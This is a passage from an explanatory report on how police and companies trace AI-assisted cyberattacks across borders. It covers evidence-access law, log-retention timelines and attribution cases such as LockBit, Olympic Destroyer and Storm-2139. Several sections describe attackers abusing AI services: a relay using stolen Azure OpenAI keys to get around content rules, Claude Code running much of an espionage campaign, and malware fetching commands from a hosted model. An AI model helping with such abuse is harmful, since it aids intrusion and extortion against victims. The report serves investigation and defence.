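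Some governments already want to add to the convention. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Chinese proposal to criminalize intentionally spreading false information with AI. China also proposes that companies providing technical support could be held liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. Russia's draft covers extremism and the criminal use of AI, and would widen electronic surveillance powers.

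The EU and its members want evidence that existing offences leave a gap before anyone adds new ones. That seems right for hacking, at least, because breaking into a network is already a crime under the convention, whether or not a model wrote the commands. Slow access to records hinders investigators far more than a lack of offences to charge. A UN meeting in January 2027 is due to consider whether to negotiate a protocol.

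### When one country's order breaks another country's law

A valid order from one country can require a provider to break another country's law. The EU's new orders can do this because US law bans providers from giving content to foreign governments. If country B ordered the US provider's European representative to hand over prompts, the company could object on those grounds. A court in country B would then weigh both countries' interests and decide whether to uphold the order. If it did, the provider might have to choose between a fine in Europe and a lawsuit in the US.

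The GDPR can block requests in the other direction. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. If US police were leading the case, they couldn't force the European provider to hand over the sorting session with a US warrant alone. Article 48 allows transfers on other legal grounds, but the provider would have to find such a ground itself and defend it to European regulators, so most companies would ask the police to use the treaty.

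China's rules are stricter. Its 2018 law on international criminal assistance forbids anyone in China from giving evidence to foreign authorities without official approval. The 2021 Data Security Law applies the same rule to any data stored in China, and a separate privacy law applies it to personal information. Companies that break the Data Security Law's rule can be fined up to five million yuan and lose their business licence.

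If the operator had sorted the firm's files with DeepSeek's hosted service, which stores its records in China, country B could not expect the company to answer an informal request. The prosecutor would have to ask the Chinese government, which might approve the request, refuse it or leave it unanswered. The approval rule also covers subscriber data, so police might not even get the account's phone number.

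China's rules, like Article 48, have a defensible purpose, which is to stop foreign police from collecting residents' data without supervision. But a request to an EU country can proceed through working treaties and independent courts, while a request to China depends much more on relations between the two governments.

### A twenty-day intrusion, day by day

Police lose the most evidence to delay when they can find each provider only through the previous one's records. Suppose the intrusion into the firm lasts from day 0 to day 20. On day 45, the police discover the US provider's role and have it preserve the operator's records. The provider deletes records after 30 days, so it has only those made after day 15. It has already deleted the records of the first three-quarters of the intrusion, including those that showed how the operator got in.

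The remaining records happen to contain a command that sent the stolen files to the European provider on day 20. The police hadn't known about that provider, which keeps records for 180 days and will delete the upload on day 200.

If the US provider answers an order in 10 days, the police learn about the European provider on day 55, with 145 days to spare. If the police have to make a formal request that takes 300 days, close to the 2013 average, they find out on day 345. By then the upload has been gone for 145 days. To find out in time, they would need the US records within 155 days, or about five months, of asking for them.

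The longer wait also puts the preserved US records at risk. A preservation request under the US statute, even if renewed, would protect them only until day 225. The Budapest Convention requires the United States to keep them preserved while it considers the request for the records, so the US authorities would need to obtain a copy before that day or make sure that the provider kept them longer.

Now suppose the European provider's login records are the only way to find the hosting company in country C. The operator logged in from the rented server on day 25. The hosting company keeps its connection records for a year, so it will delete the records from day 25 on day 390.

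| Wait for US provider | Wait for European provider | European provider found | Hosting company found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 days | Day 55 | Day 65, records available |
| 10 days | 300 days | Day 55 | Day 355, records available for 35 more days |
| 300 days | 10 days | Day 345, records gone | Never |
| 300 days | 300 days | Day 345, records gone | Never |

The second and third rows have the same total wait, but only the second leads to the hosting company. A delay at one provider affects every later provider in the chain, so if police can speed up just one request, it should usually be the first.

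In general, if police contact the first provider on day d and its answer takes w₁ days, the second provider's answer takes w₂ days, and so on, they find provider n on day

d + w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ₋₁.

Police can obtain a record that provider n made on day t and keeps for R days only if that date is no later than t + R. This assumes that they send each request on the day they receive the previous answer. In practice they would also need time to read the records, draft the next request and have it translated.

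Ten days is optimistic for the US provider. The command that reveals the European provider is content, so the conflict with US law could prevent the US provider from answering Country B directly. Country B might get the operator's name and IP addresses in ten days but wait ten months for the command it needs. If the European provider came first, the police could use the fast route for the step where speed matters most.

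### Preserving records at several providers at once

The police could avoid some of this by sending preservation requests to every likely provider on day 45, before they know which ones the operator used. They already have the operator's server address from the firm's logs, so they could ask ten AI providers to preserve the records of any account that had connected from that address since day 0.

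The European provider would then save the upload on day 45, when it was 25 days old, which would be in time even if the provider deleted records after 30 days. Without early preservation, a provider with that policy would have deleted the upload on day 50, five days before investigators would have learned of its role even with the ten-day order.

But a European Preservation Order also expires after 60 days, or 90 if extended, so the provider could stop preserving the records on day 135 unless the police had requested them by then. If the police were still waiting to learn from the US provider that the European provider mattered, they would miss that deadline as well.

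The replies to the preservation orders could solve this problem. If nine providers replied that they had no matching records, leaving only the European one, the police would know where to send a production order. They could have the session by about day 56 without waiting for the US provider, so the two waits would overlap. Even if both providers took 300 days to answer, the police would have both sets of records by about day 346, rather than day 645.

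If the address belonged to a popular VPN, ten companies might each preserve thousands of conversations from people who had nothing to do with the attack. A preservation order must be necessary and proportionate, and a request to search every customer's records for an address that many people share would probably fail that test. The address of a server that one person rented for three weeks is a much better basis for a request, especially if the request covers only those weeks.

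Police would also have to give each company enough information to find the records. Providers can object to an order that is too vague to carry out, and a provider that logs only account names couldn't search by address. The method also wouldn't work everywhere. For example, a Chinese provider has no duty to comply with country B's preservation order unless it offers services in the EU, and even then it may need the Chinese government's approval before handing over the saved records.

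## How have cybercrime investigators identified attackers when records were missing?

Some records will be gone before investigators ask for them, and some companies will refuse to hand theirs over. Police faced both problems long before attackers used AI, but they have identified many of the people responsible by combining other kinds of evidence.

### Reasoning from incomplete evidence

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes attribution as a process of gradually reducing uncertainty, which can partly succeed. It divides the work into three layers. On the technical layer, analysts use malware, network addresses and timing to establish how the attack worked. On the operational layer, they add information such as the preparation the attack required and the political situation to work out what kind of attacker was involved. On the strategic layer, senior officials ask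 who was responsible and why, and look for weaknesses in the analysis.

Investigators usually become less certain with each layer of attribution, because malware can show how an intruder got in but rarely why. Prompts are unusual because they can state the motive directly, as when an attacker asks a model how much ransom a company would pay. Investigators lose that evidence if the provider's log is missing.

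At the operational layer, analysts compare competing hypotheses. In the invented case, for example, police might suspect the subscriber in country A, who says someone stole the account.

| Evidence | If the subscriber did it | If a thief did it |
|---|---|---|
| The US provider's log names the subscriber's account | Certain | Certain |
| The sessions match working hours in country A | Likely | Quite possible |
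| The subscriber's laptop holds the engineering firm's files | Likely | Very unlikely |

The account name doesn't help police choose between the hypotheses, because both predict it. If police started with even odds, and the working hours were twice as likely under the first hypothesis, the odds would rise to 2 to 1. If finding the files were 50 times as likely under that hypothesis, finding them would then raise the odds to 100 to 1. These numbers are guesses, and Rid and Buchanan doubt that anyone can reduce attribution to a calculation. But police should spend their time on getting the laptop, because finding the files would change the odds far more than the working hours do.

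Some clues are also easy to fake. An attacker can work at night to match another country's office hours, or leave foreign words in the code. Rid and Buchanan therefore recommend using as many types of source as possible. When hackers broke into US military and research networks in the late 1990s, investigators supplemented the computer evidence with intercepted communications, human informants and overhead images of suspect buildings. They attributed the attacks to the Russian government with reasonable confidence.

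They also advise investigators to state how confident they are, in words such as "likely", and to admit what they don't know. The confidence they need depends on the consequences. A company can publicly name a suspect whenever it is satisfied. A British minister needs reasonable grounds to suspect someone before imposing sanctions, a US grand jury needs probable cause to indict, and a US civil court must usually find a claim more likely true than not. Only a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

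### A lawsuit against unknown people

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images, including sexual images of celebrities. The keys were stolen, so the account records led to those customers instead of the attackers. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group Microsoft calls Storm-2139 ran a reseller relay that sent users' requests to Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for running OpenAI's models.

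In December, Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a Virginia court. It did not know where they lived and could identify them only by their websites and tools, CyberScoop reported. The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on.

The lawsuit then led to more evidence. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how members began blaming each other after the court unsealed the case in January. In channels Microsoft was watching, they speculated about who the defendants were. One post claimed that a developer known as "Fiz" had leaked his real first name on two code-sharing sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members also emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse others.

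By the end of February, Microsoft had named four people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations.

Leads like these need care, because rivals gain by shifting the blame, and a stranger can share a first name with a suspect. Microsoft states the four names as fact but says only that the defendants "appear" to live in the locations it gives. It does not explain how much each identification relied on the tips, and it never learned how the group had stolen all the keys.

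The relay may also have held better records than Microsoft did. Azure OpenAI normally deleted prompts after 30 days, but the relay's software also logged them and saved the images to an AWS server, with signed labels naming Azure OpenAI as the source. Some defendants had versions of the relay for other companies' models, and teiss' *Microsoft sues cybercriminals for breaching Azure OpenAI platform* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Google among the apparent targets. One seized relay could therefore replace missing logs from several providers.

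Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the Storm-2139 case to police in the US and abroad. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* shows that its civil suits can lead to punishment. Fifteen months after Microsoft acted against a group that sold phishing kits, an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison. The document records no arrests for Storm-2139.

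### LockBit, from a name to a guilty plea

The LockBit group supplied other criminals, known as affiliates, with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The group extracted at least $500 million from more than 2,500 victims, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Dual Russian And Israeli National Extradited To The United States*.

In February 2024, the UK's National Crime Agency and its partners broke into and took control of LockBit's systems. Each affiliate had a control panel, and a U.S. Department of Justice indictment alleges that the group's administrator hosted all the panels on his own infrastructure. By getting into that infrastructure, police obtained data on the whole network without asking each affiliate's hosting company for records. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports 194 affiliates, of whom 148 had built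 attacks.

The public evidence against individual LockBit members varies widely. In May 2024, the US, the UK and Australia named the group's administrator, known online as LockBitSupp, as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and sanctioned him. The US also charged him. The American sanctions notice listed his email and street addresses, passport number and tax number, according to Krebs on Security (2024).

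LockBitSupp told a reporter that the authorities had the wrong man, according to The Record's *In interview, LockbitSupp says authorities outed the wrong guy*. He also complained that the charges did not explain how investigators had linked him to Khoroshev, according to Krebs on Security's *How Did Authorities Identify the Alleged Lockbit Boss?* (2024). A guilty man would say the same, but the second complaint is reasonable because passport details identify Khoroshev without showing that he is LockBitSupp. A court may never test the link, because Russia does not extradite its citizens.

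The published case against Rostislav Panev, an alleged LockBit developer arrested in Israel in August 2024, is much stronger. Police searched his computer and found login details for the group's control panel and for a hidden store of its source code. He had discussed with the group's administrator, on a criminal forum, work on the panel and the software. The administrator had sent him about $10,000 a month in cryptocurrency, more than $230,000 in all. Panev admitted to Israeli investigators that he had done paid programming for the group.

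Each piece of evidence makes an innocent explanation of the others harder to believe. Somebody might have planted the passwords, but that person would also have had to fake the messages and pay Panev for almost two years. When the US announced his extradition in March 2025, prosecutors had not yet proved the charges against him. Two affiliates had already pleaded guilty and been convicted without a trial.

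### Planted clues and expired logs

An attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea shows that technical evidence can mislead investigators. During the opening ceremony, malware later called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the organisers' computer systems, including Wi-Fi and ticketing. Researchers soon found features of the malware that pointed to North Korea, and others that pointed to China or Russia.

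The most convincing clue linking Olympic Destroyer to Lazarus, a North Korean group, was faked. It was the Rich header, a block of data that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a finished program to record how it was built. The header in one Olympic Destroyer sample exactly matched the header in Lazarus malware. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky compared it with the rest of the program and found that someone had copied it from the Lazarus malware, because the header described tools from the late 1990s but the code contained signs of much newer ones.

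Discovering the forgery let investigators rule out the obvious answer, but they still had to find out who was responsible. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, FireEye researcher Michael Matonis traced infected documents from the same campaign to internet infrastructure that hackers had used against US election authorities in 2016. In 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. Changing a few bytes in a file is much easier than inventing a years-long history of servers and domain names. AI models probably increase this difference in difficulty, because they can rewrite code or translate its comments in minutes.

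When logs have expired, investigators may never learn exactly how an attack happened, even if they know who did it. In 2023, Chinese hackers read the email of senior US officials by forging logins with a stolen Microsoft signing key. Microsoft suggested that the key had leaked in a 2021 crash report, but it had already deleted the logs that could have proved this. It later admitted that it had not found a crash report containing the key. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. The State Department had discovered the intrusion only because it paid for more detailed logs than many customers had.

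Surviving logs can also implicate the wrong person. In 2012, Japanese police arrested four people after tracing online threats to their internet connections. Some confessed, but a programmer named Yusuke Katayama had infected their computers and posted the threats through them. Katayama taunted the police and attached a memory card to a cat's collar, and security cameras filmed him near the cat. While on trial, he used a phone to send a message meant to show that the real culprit was still free, but officers had seen him bury that phone. He then confessed.

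### Mistakes, payments and joint teams

Katayama's buried phone is an extreme example of a common kind of mistake. Rid and Buchanan cite the operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, who advertised it under a username he had once used alongside his real email address. They also cite a leader of the hacking group Anonymous who forgot just once to hide his IP address before joining a chat. Evidence of such mistakes can survive for years on forums or other people's servers, so investigators can use it even if the original company didn't keep its logs. The résumés in the OALABS case were a similar lead.

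Payments are hard to avoid because criminals want to profit and have to pay for servers and staff. LockBit's administrator paid Panev through services that mix many people's cryptocurrency to hide its source, but investigators still traced the payments. Payment records can also last much longer than stored prompts.

Few police forces could have gathered all this evidence alone. Authorities in twelve other countries helped the US investigate LockBit. Their joint operation seized more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and took down 34 servers in eight countries, including the US and UK, according to The Stack's *LockBit leader revealed*.

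These successes, like the recovered agent logs, over-represent careless attackers. Rid and Buchanan acknowledge that the most convincing published evidence usually came from an attacker's mistake, and that careful attackers take longer to identify.

### When a model leaves no provider log

Some operations in 2026 used models that left no log at an AI provider. The Malian surveillance system ran on local models, and the Spanish-speaking operator in Cisco Talos' collection may have switched to an open-weight model. These cases don't show how common the practice is.

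An open-weight model may still run on a company's servers. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described LameHug, malware that ran on a victim's computer and got commands from a Chinese open-weight model through the hosting company Hugging Face. Researchers at the security company SentinelOne found that such malware has to contain its prompts and access keys. A victim could therefore recover the prompts from the malware, and investigators could use the keys to ask the host about specific accounts.

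In the invented case, the operator ran the extortion model on a rented server in country C. If the European provider also refused to answer, investigators could try these substitutes:

| Evidence | What it could add | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting and payment records | Who rented the server, when they logged in, what else the same card or wallet paid for | The renter used a false name or stolen card |
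| The server's disk | The model, drafts of the extortion messages, saved prompts | The operator or the next customer wiped it |
| The operator's laptop and phone | Stolen files, passwords for the server, the sorted list from the European provider | Police need a suspect before they can seize them |
| Local agent logs | Commands sent to the victim, files sent to another provider | They may be incomplete or altered |
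| The victim's own records | Connections, copied files, the messages and any ransom payment | They rarely reveal which model the operator used |

Police should go to the hosting company early, because they can copy the disk only while the operator's data is still on it. They may also target a host that protects criminals. Spanish police arrested the owner of one such company and seized nine servers that LockBit had used, according to Sophos' *Operation Cronos continues*.

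A missing provider log matters less in court than earlier in the investigation, when police are still trying to identify the attacker. Prosecutors in an extortion case have to prove who sent the message, but not which model wrote it, because extortion is a crime whether a person or a model wrote the message. If the suspect's laptop contains the message, the stolen files and the password for the server that sent it, the provider's record of the prompt adds little.

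The European provider's failure to respond matters more if the sorting session is the only evidence linking the thief to the extortionist. Without that evidence, the operator could claim to have sold the files to someone else. Police could test that claim by looking for a payment from a buyer, or for the sorted list on the operator's devices.

### Attribution by AI companies

AI companies increasingly name attackers too. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how a group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The report called the group Chinese state-sponsored, without qualification, but did not present its evidence for this or give any server addresses or file hashes.

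Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, argued that existing defences would probably catch the publicly available tools the group used, and that the missing indicators suggested Anthropic did not want to be challenged. Other critics pointed out that potential victims could not use the report to search their own networks for signs of the attack. Outsiders could not assess the attribution without the indicators, but these criticisms don't show that it was wrong.

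Anthropic said in its report that it had informed affected organisations, the authorities and industry partners. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, later gave reporters some of the reasons for linking the group to the Chinese state. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state operations, its targets matched the interests of China's security ministry, and its members worked office hours. The infrastructure is the strongest evidence, but outsiders could not check it. The office hours are the weakest because they are easy to imitate.

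Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details makes an attribution more credible, lets others improve it and helps potential victims defend themselves. They accept that publicity can also warn the attackers. One espionage group shut down within an hour of Kaspersky's report on it. The risk of warning the attackers was a weaker reason for secrecy in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic had already banned the accounts. Protecting victims and detection methods was a better reason, but it would not normally prevent a company from publishing the address of an attacker's server.

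Anthropic has since improved its practice. In September 2026, it described the same campaign as "suspected state-sponsored", which better fits the public evidence, and it published indicators for some newer cases. It was also more careful in attributing attacks by a Russian-speaking group that targeted Ukrainian officials and drone makers. It called its attribution "consistent with" public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for hackers whom the US and UK governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

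An AI provider can read an attacker's instructions to its models, which few other investigators see. But it normally can't intercept phone calls, search homes or, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2025, see what the attacker does with other companies' models. It is therefore better able to describe an operation than to identify who ordered it.

In the September report, Anthropic also states that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation." It had seen a hacktivist, individual criminals and a state espionage operator each sustain attacks on many victims, which it says until recently would have taken many skilled people. The OALABS case supports this, since the intruder broke into 14 companies with vague instructions. The claim weakens one possible argument for the November attribution, that a well-organised campaign implies a government.

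However, some kinds of sophistication narrow the list of suspects. Rid and Buchanan cite Stuxnet, malware that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. Its makers needed confidential details of the plant and probably real centrifuges for testing. An AI model can write excellent code for someone who has neither. Investigators should therefore give less weight to the quality of the code and more to what the attacker had to know, own or pay for.

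Using AI also doesn't necessarily make an attacker careful. The ShinyHunters affiliate who exposed a server address also exposed several access tokens, despite running a system that scanned 1.8 million Android apps for other people's passwords and keys. Ten years ago, investigators might have attributed the system and the mistakes to different people, but one person with a coding agent could now easily be responsible for both.

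### How often cybercrime leads to a conviction

No country publishes a reliable figure for the share of hackers it convicts. The US think tank Third Way estimated in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018) that about 3 in 1,000 cybercrimes reported to the FBI's complaint centre led to an arrest. Allowing for unreported crimes, it put the rate nearer 1 in 2,000. These estimates are old and include many ordinary frauds as well as hacking. They also divide arrests by incidents, so if police arrest someone who attacked a thousand companies, only one of those attacks counts as having led to an arrest.

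German police reported a much higher rate, solving about 32% of roughly 134,000 cybercrimes in 2023. But they count a case as solved when they identify a suspect, even if no court convicts anyone. The figure also excludes offences committed from abroad, which are probably the hardest to solve and the most relevant to an attack spread across several countries.

By March 2025, prosecutors in New Jersey had charged five alleged LockBit affiliates and convicted two, or about 1% of the 194 that police had counted. The true rate is higher, because other countries made arrests too, and some of the 194 may be usernames that police never connected to a person. A fall in attacks is another measure of success. The National Crime Agency reported that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK fell by 73% after police seized its systems, although most of the affiliates were still free.
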